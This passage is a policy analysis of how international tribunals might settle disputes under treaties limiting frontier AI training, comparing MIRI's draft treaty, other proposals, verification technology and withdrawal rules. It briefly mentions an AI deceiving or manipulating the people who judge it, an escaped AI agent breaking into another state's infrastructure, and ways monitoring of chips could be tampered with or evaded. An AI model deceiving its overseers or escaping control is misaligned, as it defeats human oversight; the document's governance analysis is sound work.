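In the November version, the Council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Apparently, either could therefore block a finding against itself, as losing governments could under the old GATT trade system. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that these countries lead in AI and no agreement would work without both. The second version should therefore be easier for Washington and Beijing to sign, but Article XI would do little to resolve the most important kind of dispute, in which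 one of them accuses the other.

MIRI borrowed much of the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives governments ten days to answer a request for clarification. MIRI halved that to five because AI changes so quickly. It also reversed the rule for approving surprise inspections. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. MIRI's first version requires a majority in favour. The second requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

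Scher and colleagues note in their commentary that the Chemical Weapons Convention also encourages parties to take disputes to the ICJ where appropriate. They add that their Council's recommendations could go to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. But their Article XI does not mention the ICJ, so it would not give the court jurisdiction.

MIRI's texts offer better ways to establish the facts. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Much of the evidence would therefore exist before anyone made an accusation. Governments could add satellite images and other intelligence, and would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but the inspectors would need its approval, which would give it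 a chance to stall.

The main legal question would often be simple as well. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many. Anyone who breaks the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would have to prove the size of a run but not the intention behind it. The ban on research that advances AI is harder to apply, because two governments could sincerely disagree about whether it covers a paper on more efficient training.

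Scher and colleagues hope the process will be quick enough for governments to wait for a ruling before taking protective action, but Article XI sets no deadline for the ruling itself. In an emergency, a government may also act first and leave the Council to review the action afterwards. Under the November version, if the United States bombed a data centre, it could veto any finding that the strike was unjustified.

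Other writers on limiting AI also leave enforcement to governments. Finke expects that violations would lead to sanctions or a complaint to the Security Council, and that parties would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also describes a more ambitious idea, in which the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt AI development by withholding them. Like the bank that held Iran's money, these keys would make it possible to enforce a ruling without the loser's cooperation. But each party could withhold its keys without waiting for a ruling, so governments would still need a way to settle whether a party had done so unfairly.

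### An adjudicator that reports to politicians

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general treaty on AI's benefits and risks, with a specific protocol on safety. The protocol would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. The least risky would need no common rules, the next would need a licence, and more dangerous ones could be built only in a joint international laboratory. Nobody could build the most dangerous systems until they became safer. Governments would have strong reasons to dispute a model's classification, because it could move a profitable model from a company to the laboratory or prohibit it.

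One of the five institutions the protocol lists is an "adjudicator", which would decide disputes between states by applying existing international law and any rules the protocol's political council adopts. It would also hear cases from places whose own law is inadequate, for example because they have no rules on who pays for harm caused by AI. This could let private victims bring cases, though Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not say who could do so.

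The adjudicator would report its findings to the political council and recommend remedies or penalties, and the council would decide on enforcement. The adjudicator's findings would therefore carry less weight than an ICJ judgment, which is binding. The proposal does not specify the adjudicator's members, procedure or deadlines. Separate institutions would assess the risk of AI systems and monitor compliance, so the adjudicator would presumably rely on them for facts. Where the science is uncertain, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base decisions on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, which would put a government defending its own developer at a disadvantage.

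### Human rights courts, new and old

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) propose a convention that would require AI systems to respect negative rights. These are rights to be left unharmed, such as the right to life and the protection of property, rather than rights to receive something, such as education. Bajgar and Horenovsky chose negative rights because almost every country already protects them. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

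Cases against developers and operators would begin in national courts, or in courts of the European Union. Because the subject is technical, governments could create specialised courts, including a new European one. A case would become international if a state seemed to be breaking the convention or failing to enforce it. An international agency could then settle disputes between states through a hierarchy of commissions, the lowest of which might be national. A lower body facing a new question could ask a higher one for guidance, much as national judges send preliminary references to the European Court of Justice. Local bodies would keep some freedom to reflect local values.

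National authorities would still handle enforcement, giving orders to a developer they can fine. Bajgar and Horenovsky concede that a country might ignore parts of the convention.

Bajgar and Horenovsky also propose that future AI systems learn to predict how the courts and commissions would judge a planned action, and drop any plan that they would probably condemn. One judgment could then change the behaviour of many machines without another lawsuit. But a capable AI would also have a reason to deceive or manipulate the people judging it, which Bajgar and Horenovsky treat as an open problem. As a partial answer, they suggest letting the commissions revise a decision years later, using better AI tools to detect deception. This might discourage cheating, but disputes between governments would be harder to end, because the loser could always hope for another decision.

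A simpler option is to use existing human rights tribunals. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite McGregor and colleagues (2019), who propose international human rights law as a framework for holding the users of algorithms to account. The main advantage is that nobody has to negotiate a new court, because the European and Inter-American courts already have judges, procedures and decades of case law. In 2024, the European court also held Switzerland responsible for failing to protect people from climate change, a danger that private companies largely cause. Someone in France might similarly complain that the French government had failed to control a dangerous American model.

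The defendant would be France, not the American developer, and the applicant would have to try the French courts first, which can take years. No international human rights court can hear a case against the United States or China, where the leading developers are based. Existing tribunals are therefore best suited to claims that a member government let its own residents come to harm, and could do little about a secret training run in either country.

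### Learning from the International Criminal Court

A treaty that limits AI would mostly restrict private companies, whereas arms-control treaties mostly restrict governments. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, argues that its designers should therefore study the International Criminal Court (ICC), the leading example of an international body that enforces duties on people instead of states. He worries that a company could break the rules in a lax country and then sell the resulting AI elsewhere. National regulators can inspect what a company does in their own country, but can't reasonably be expected to check its operations everywhere.

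Pearce would borrow two features of the ICC. One is complementarity, which would give national authorities the first chance to act. The other is a detailed set of duties obliging other countries to cooperate, which matters because an AI company, its staff and its data centres may be in different countries. Many governments have ignored such duties when the ICC wanted someone arrested, but a regulator seeking documents or a fine might ask less of them.

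Pearce acknowledges that the ICC is an imperfect comparison because it tries individuals, not corporations, for crimes far worse than training too large a model. He also considers governments unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. He suggests penalties more like those of the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million for prohibited uses of AI. MIRI goes further in a footnote to its draft treaty, suggesting that governments might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence to humanity's detriment.

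### The proposals side by side

Pearce offers lessons for a future treaty and no procedure of his own, so the table compares the other four designs.

| | MIRI's first version | MIRI's November 2025 version | Framework convention | Human rights convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may bring a case | Any member state | Any member state | States, and possibly others | Not specified for national courts; states at the agency |
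| Who decides | Fifteen governments, by majority | The United States and China, by consensus | An adjudicator with no stated membership | National or specialised courts, then commissions |
| Law | Treaty limits on chips, training and research | Much the same | International law and rules the council adopts | A convention on negative rights, and case law |
| Facts | Monitoring, inspections, intelligence, whistleblowers | The same, plus separate American and Chinese checks | A monitoring agency and a scientific commission | Courts, and monitoring by the agency |
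| Deadlines | 36 hours and 5 days to reply, none for a ruling | The same | None | None |
| Binding result | Partly: the council can require some steps and recommend others | The same | No, the adjudicator only recommends | Yes in national courts; states decide how much power the agency has |
| Enforcement | Member states, by force as a last resort | The same | Political council and member states | National authorities |

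Of the five proposals, including Pearce's, only Bajgar and Horenovsky's clearly provides for judges. The framework convention's adjudicator might include judges. Both versions of MIRI's proposal leave the decision to governments, and Pearce recommends learning from a court but does not propose one. Even Bajgar and Horenovsky do not say who would appoint the international decision-makers or how long they would serve, and they leave the design of the institutions to later work.

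All five proposals treat developers as a danger to control, and none clearly gives a company in Anthropic's position a way to challenge a government. MIRI's November version could create more disputes between companies and governments. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve in writing any training run above 10²² operations, and either could refuse. If a Chinese inspector stopped an American company's project, the US government could complain under Article XI, but the company could not.

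### What governments had created by late 2026

Governments have also set up their own bodies. The largest new one is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China was the first of the then 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, as Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports. The same report also has the agreement itself entering into force that day, which may be a mistake, because the agreement needs three ratifications. The United States has not joined, though China's ambassador urged it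 to in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the agreement creates only a Council of member states and a Secretariat, so the organisation has no court. The tasks he lists include sharing technology, coordinating national strategies and aligning technical standards, all for civilian AI, but none involves deciding disputes. The Council may create further bodies, so it could add a disputes panel later. It normally decides by consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds vote, which would make adding a panel easier than in an organisation where one member can block any decision.

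The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum that first met in July 2026. Neither can adjudicate disputes. Magliveras adds that neither can produce binding rules and that UN members are not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The panel's reports could help a future tribunal with general questions, such as what a certain kind of model can do, but they would not establish whether a particular company had broken a limit.

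Europe has gone furthest towards binding law. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, but no state had ratified it by August 2026, according to Magliveras. The convention would not create a court, leaving governments to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose. It also contains no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

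Trager sees little hope that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now. He proposes a new international body to set AI standards, partly modelled on the boards that govern global finance. Such boards, including the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, publish rules that have no legal force until national regulators adopt them. A standard gives a regulator or judge something definite to apply, though it does not settle a dispute by itself. In 2023 Trager and other researchers had suggested a way to enforce such standards. An international organisation would certify countries that regulate AI properly, and members would refuse imports made with AI from countries without a certificate. Withdrawing a certificate would work much like a ruling against a government, enforced by customs officers in other countries.

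## How far the conditions hold for frontier AI disputes

No tribunal has ruled on a frontier AI dispute, so we can only infer how such a tribunal would fare from courts that deal with trade, borders, crimes and human rights. An invented case helps show where that inference is weak.

Suppose states A and B have joined a treaty that forbids training any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The treaty sets up a tribunal of independent judges with compulsory jurisdiction over disputes between members. A accuses a developer in B of breaking the limit. A has satellite images of a data centre that houses about 50,000 advanced chips, and power readings suggesting that the chips were busy for 90 days. B denies the accusation and withholds the logs of what the chips computed, saying they are security secrets.

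A's evidence doesn't settle the main question, which is whether the chips were used for a training run over the treaty's limit. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips fall well short of that during training, partly because they wait for data. In 90 days, 50,000 chips would do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% of full speed, which is over the limit, but about 9.7 × 10²⁵ at 25%, which is just under it. The chips might instead have been running an existing model for customers, which the treaty allows.

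Suppose the judges rule for A anyway, and order B to take the model out of use and admit inspectors.

### Who would act on the ruling

B's government would pass the two-part test of recognition and meaningful action if it said the ruling bound it and ordered the developer to withdraw the model. Governments can act quickly when they want to, as the US Commerce Department showed with Anthropic in June 2026. But the developer might sue in B's courts. If B is the United States, its judges might refuse to enforce the tribunal's ruling, as they did with an international ruling in *Medellin*. The model could then stay in use even though the tribunal had authority with B's government.

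Other governments and their judges could respond even if B did nothing, as Ireland did after the ruling against Britain on prisoners' votes. A regulator in state C might adopt the tribunal's way of counting operations and stop a run it would otherwise have allowed. A judge in C might rely on the ruling if the developer challenged that decision. But few countries host training runs near the limit, so few governments would have a chance to show that they accepted the ruling.

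Lawyers would probably take an interest early. Citing a ruling by the tribunal would count as recognition. Meaningful action could include developers' lawyers telling their clients to keep logs in a form the tribunal accepts, or cloud companies requiring this in their contracts.

The public in B is the least promising audience. The survey experiments suggest that people mainly judge a ruling by its result, and an order to switch off a model that millions of people use would be unpopular. Endorsement by one of B's own courts might help if people trust that court.

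### Which conditions are in place

| Condition that helped other courts | For frontier AI | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat litigants | Open to design | Trademark owners in the Andes |
| Private access | Open to design | Importers at the European Court of Justice |
| Few alternatives to litigation | Absent | East African businesses, which had easier routes |
| Low political stakes | Absent | ICJ orders about wars |
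| Professional agencies as allies | Open to design | Andean patent and trademark offices |
| A specialist bar | Absent so far | Trade lawyers at the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Support from the United States and China | Absent | The WTO's Appellate Body |

A ban on very large training runs would produce few cases. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected regulators to deal with only five to ten companies, each doing a frontier run once or twice a year. A treaty that also required permission for smaller runs, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does for every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would produce many more decisions to dispute. Handling those requests would be closer to the work of a trademark office, which is where the Andean Tribunal's caseload came from.

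A treaty could easily let private parties bring cases. In the invented case, a rival developer might know about the forbidden run before any government did. But companies in East Africa and the Caribbean avoided suing governments they depended on, and AI developers might do the same because they need governments for export licences and contracts. Some would also be tempted to file complaints just to slow down a competitor.

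Governments already have other ways to handle AI disputes. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. If A and B were the United States and China, they would probably talk privately first, because private talks reveal less than a lawsuit. A could also cut off B's supply of chips without anyone's permission.

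The political stakes in frontier AI disputes are very high. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that thinks this way will see a ruling against its leading developer as a threat to national security.

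The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, are potential allies for a tribunal. Belfield lists ten countries and the European Union as founders of a network of these institutes. Their staff could understand a technical ruling, but they don't yet have much need for one. The British institute, for instance, tests models by agreement with developers. The institutes would be more useful allies if, like the Andean offices, they regularly granted or refused applications.

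A specialist bar cannot form until there are cases. If companies could appear before the tribunal, a bar might form quickly, because European lawyers specialised where clients could pay them, and AI developers can pay.

Neither the United States nor China supports binding adjudication. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two presidents agreed in November that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Washington's treatment of the Appellate Body is an even worse sign, because the United States had helped to create that court.

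### Why B might cheat

The dispute over the training run looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Scher and colleagues write that developers who worry about the risks are stuck in a collective action problem. Finke describes a race in which companies want, or claim to want, to slow down but fear being overtaken. If the dispute does have this structure, a ruling would not remove B's reason to cheat.

Publicly establishing that B cheated would still help, but only if B will need other states' cooperation later. If B expects the forbidden model to give it a permanent advantage, the threat of retaliation next year won't deter it. B may be wrong about that, since leads in AI are short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone.

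The incentives change if both governments think an uncontrolled model could kill everyone. Each would then prefer to stop as long as the other stopped, and would cheat only because it suspected the other of cheating. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A credible finding that B had obeyed the treaty would be as useful as a finding that it had cheated, because it would remove A's reason to start its own run. Bessent's remarks about keeping a lead suggest that Washington does not see the problem this way, at least for now.

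Other AI disputes are closer to coordination problems. Governments need to agree on whether later stages of training count towards the limit and when two linked runs count as one. The new channel between Washington and Beijing raises a similar question. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that its value depends on how the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. On such questions, both sides may care more about having the same answer than about which answer it is, so a ruling could work as a focal point.

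### Evidence that only the defendant has

A voluntary investigation is the best recent guide to how B might treat its logs. METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

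Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could give rivals a roadmap. That is a good reason to keep evidence from the public, and B could also use it in court to argue for withholding the logs from A, since a lawsuit would be an easy way for A to get B's best training methods if the logs contain them.

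METR's work suggests a partial solution, in which neutral experts see everything and publish only their conclusions. Such experts can reach their own judgments. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also shown METR unredacted material for an earlier paper, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

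But Anthropic invited METR, while B would be an unwilling defendant. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports that METR found several plausible interpretations for much of the redacted evidence, and that its team disagreed on some points. Counting operations should be easier than estimating how much AI speeds up research. Still, either A would have to accept a finding against it, or B would have to accept one against its developer, based on evidence that at least one of them could not examine.

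International courts have faced secret evidence before. In the *Corfu Channel* case, decided in 1949, Britain refused to hand over naval orders, and the ICJ drew no conclusion from the refusal. Because Albania controlled the waters where mines had damaged British warships, the judges let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. They also sent naval experts, who reported that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, decided in 2007, however, the ICJ declined to order Serbia to produce unredacted records of its defence council, and then found that Bosnia had not proved Serbia directed the Srebrenica massacre.

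An AI treaty could set a firmer rule. Once A had produced serious evidence, such as the satellite images and power readings, B would have to show the logs to neutral experts or the judges would presume a violation. B might still prefer to lose the case and keep the secret, but other governments would then know that it had refused even a confidential check.

A better approach is to create the evidence before anyone complains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers storing sensitive data for later verification and re-running part of a workload to check what a developer declared. In the invented case, B could have sealed its logs when the run began, and experts could have repeated a sample of the computation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic into and out of a cluster without a processor that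 both sides have to trust. This produces raw evidence of how the chips were used, but someone still has to decide whether that use was legal.

Much of the technology a treaty needs is not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. The rules he examined in the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that companies reported themselves. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even if work had started when he published in April 2026, they would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest, and possibly 2034. Some existing chips have counters that could help, but their makers designed them for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's basic software might tamper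 with them. Programs that recognise training from power use and network traffic have been 95% accurate when the operator cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to disguise the training.

B's data centre is at least visible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors could control known sites and shut them down if monitoring fails. Hidden sites are the greater problem. Satellites reliably find facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 top-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but its survey of large data centres located only 15% of them.

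A stricter limit is easier to break in secret because exceeding it takes fewer chips or less time. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, but three days to reach the 10²⁴ limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. A thousand chips, probably too few to detect by satellite, could reach that lower limit in about a month. A tribunal can rule on a suspected run only if someone finds evidence of it.

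### Slow courts and fast models

The ICJ took about fourteen months to reach its final judgment in *Avena*, which was quick for that court. The Philippines waited about three and a half years for its award against China, and the Iran-United States tribunal took seven years to decide whether Iran had to top up an account. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that pace, Anthropic alone would finish about ten more in the time *Avena* took.

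A late ruling could still be useful, because the forbidden model might still be in service, or its developer might have used it to build later ones. But an order to withdraw a model achieves little once others have copied it. METR's investigation took eleven weeks with the company's help, which suggests that careful fact-finding takes at least about that long. At least one of the three training runs ended in that time.

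Tribunals can act faster on narrow questions. At the Olympic Games, temporary panels of the Court of Arbitration for Sport normally decide within 24 hours. When a state asks the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order the release of a detained ship, the tribunal's rules provide for a hearing within 15 days and a judgment within 14 days after that. But these cases involve few facts, and the gatekeeper or government that must act is usually easy to identify.

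For the training run, the sensible first step is an interim order to preserve the logs and keep the model on its current computers. The ICJ took less than a month to issue its first order in *Avena*. States often disobey the ICJ's interim orders, but many of those orders required them to stop fighting or to protect people they were attacking. Keeping records is much less demanding, and if B destroyed them, the judges could hold that against it. An order to switch off the model before the hearing would be harder to justify, and B would be much less likely to obey it.

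### What a treaty could do better

A new tribunal should probably start with technical questions, such as how to count operations or whether a site has to be declared. The Andean Tribunal and the law-of-the-sea tribunals handled such questions well, though the Andean Tribunal's success did not spread beyond its narrow field. But a tribunal could count operations correctly and still miss much of what the treaty was meant to control. METR, for example, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic.

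Expert assessors could sit with the judges, read the sealed logs and explain them. Each state might choose some of the assessors, and the rest could come from countries neither side controls, similar to how judges are chosen for the Iran-United States tribunal. A rival's national should not have the deciding vote, given how Americans reacted to a Chinese judge in the ICJ experiment. Neutral experts would be difficult to find because many people who understand frontier training have worked for a company with an interest in the result.

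References from national courts would help in some countries. A developer fined by its own regulator could ask a judge to refer a question about the treaty, though its lawyers would probably have to do much of the work on the reference, as in Europe. The procedure would not help A in the invented case, because no one in B is likely to sue over a run that B's government wants to protect. It would also constrain countries with independent courts more than others, and the US government would surely raise this difference between itself and China. A useful precaution would be to delay the treaty's entry into force until each member has passed a law making rulings enforceable at home.

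The companies that supply chips would be the most powerful gatekeepers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Belfield proposes allowing only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI to import advanced chips. Under that scheme, a ruling could suspend B's certificate. If B had no chip industry, it would then find it hard to build its next data centre, though the chips it already owned would still work.

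This method is weaker against the two leading powers, the United States and China. Taiwan, home of TSMC, depends on the United States for its security and is unlikely to refuse it chips on a tribunal's orders. China is building its own supply, and the United States already restricts what China can buy. On 16 November 2026, the United States tightened those rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A threat to cut off chips would have little force against China because it is already largely cut off. A promise to restore access in return for compliance might have more, but the United States would have to let a tribunal decide when to lift its export controls.

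Cloud access is easier to switch off and on again, which would suit interim orders, but a cutoff would affect only developers that rent their computers. B's developer could avoid one by owning its data centre.

Each developer could also put a deposit in escrow before a large run and lose it if the judges found a violation. To deter cheating, the deposit must be at least the expected gain divided by the chance of being caught and losing the case. If breaking the limit is worth $10 billion and that chance is one in four, the developer must deposit at least $40 billion. That might work for a company seeking profit, but a government seeking military advantage could reimburse the developer and treat the deposit as part of the cost.

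### Whether a leading AI power could be bound

If B is the United States or China, there is a strong case that no design would work. Major powers have refused to obey courts on matters much less important to them than leadership in AI, and their later concessions usually came when little was at stake. B also holds the evidence and can finish another model before the judges decide. The supply of chips gives the tribunal no independent leverage over either country. The United States could also block the appointment of judges if the treaty required consensus, as it has at the WTO. Without that power, it might not join.

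The best reply starts with a scenario that Washington and Beijing have already found worth discussing, in which an escaped AI agent from one country breaks into the other's infrastructure. Neither government could easily tell an accident from an attack, and researcher Christopher LaRoche has warned that it is unclear how either would reassure the other. Both would lose from an unnecessary confrontation, so a quick finding by experts they had both accepted in advance could help even if nobody could enforce it. A powerful country may also comply with a ruling because other countries can hurt it, as the United States did when Europe threatened to retaliate over steel.

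B's government may be divided too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump did not. Companies that want a limit on everyone have reason to support a ruling against a rival that breaks it, though their support would be less certain if the ruling were against them.

This reply is persuasive for incidents and technical disputes, and for countries that depend on imported chips. It does not hold for the invented case if B is a leading power that believes the forbidden run will put it ahead. The tribunal might still influence other governments in that case, but A would be unwise to rely on it for protection.

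### Leaving the agreement

B could also leave the treaty. Most comparable agreements allow withdrawal. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice and the Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year, according to Finke. In 2002 the United States used such a clause to leave the treaty limiting missile defences, and it has since left the Paris Agreement the same way more than once. Russia instead suspended its participation in its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, accusing the Americans of non-compliance.

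Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an agreement that limits AI, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months and members need time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. That period is sensible for national security, but it creates a problem for a court. B could give notice on the day A complained and be free to train larger models about ten months before the court ruled, even if the case moved as quickly as *Avena*.

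A treaty can let the court keep its power to rule on what B did before leaving. Colombia withdrew from the treaty that let Nicaragua sue it, but the withdrawal took a year to take effect. Nicaragua filed a new case the day before the year ended, and the ICJ ruled on it in 2022. With only four months' notice, A would have much less time to discover the run and file.

The treaty could also stop a member from leaving while a case against it was pending. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons similarly bars a state at war from leaving until the war ends. No country with nuclear weapons has signed that treaty. These countries have more basic reasons to stay out, since the treaty bans their weapons, but a strict exit clause may also keep out the governments it is meant to bind.

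Penalizing exit may work better than forbidding it. Under Belfield's plan, a country that dropped its certified regulation would lose the right to import advanced chips, so most governments would hesitate to leave. That penalty would deter the United States less. If it left, a notice period would mainly warn other countries, which is still better for them than learning about a secret training run afterwards.

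Finke also suggests limiting the first agreement to five years, with a possible two-year extension. A short agreement is easier to sign while nobody knows how dangerous future models will be. But the European Court of Justice took more than two decades to secure its authority with national judges, and an AI tribunal might have only five years before governments decided whether to keep it.
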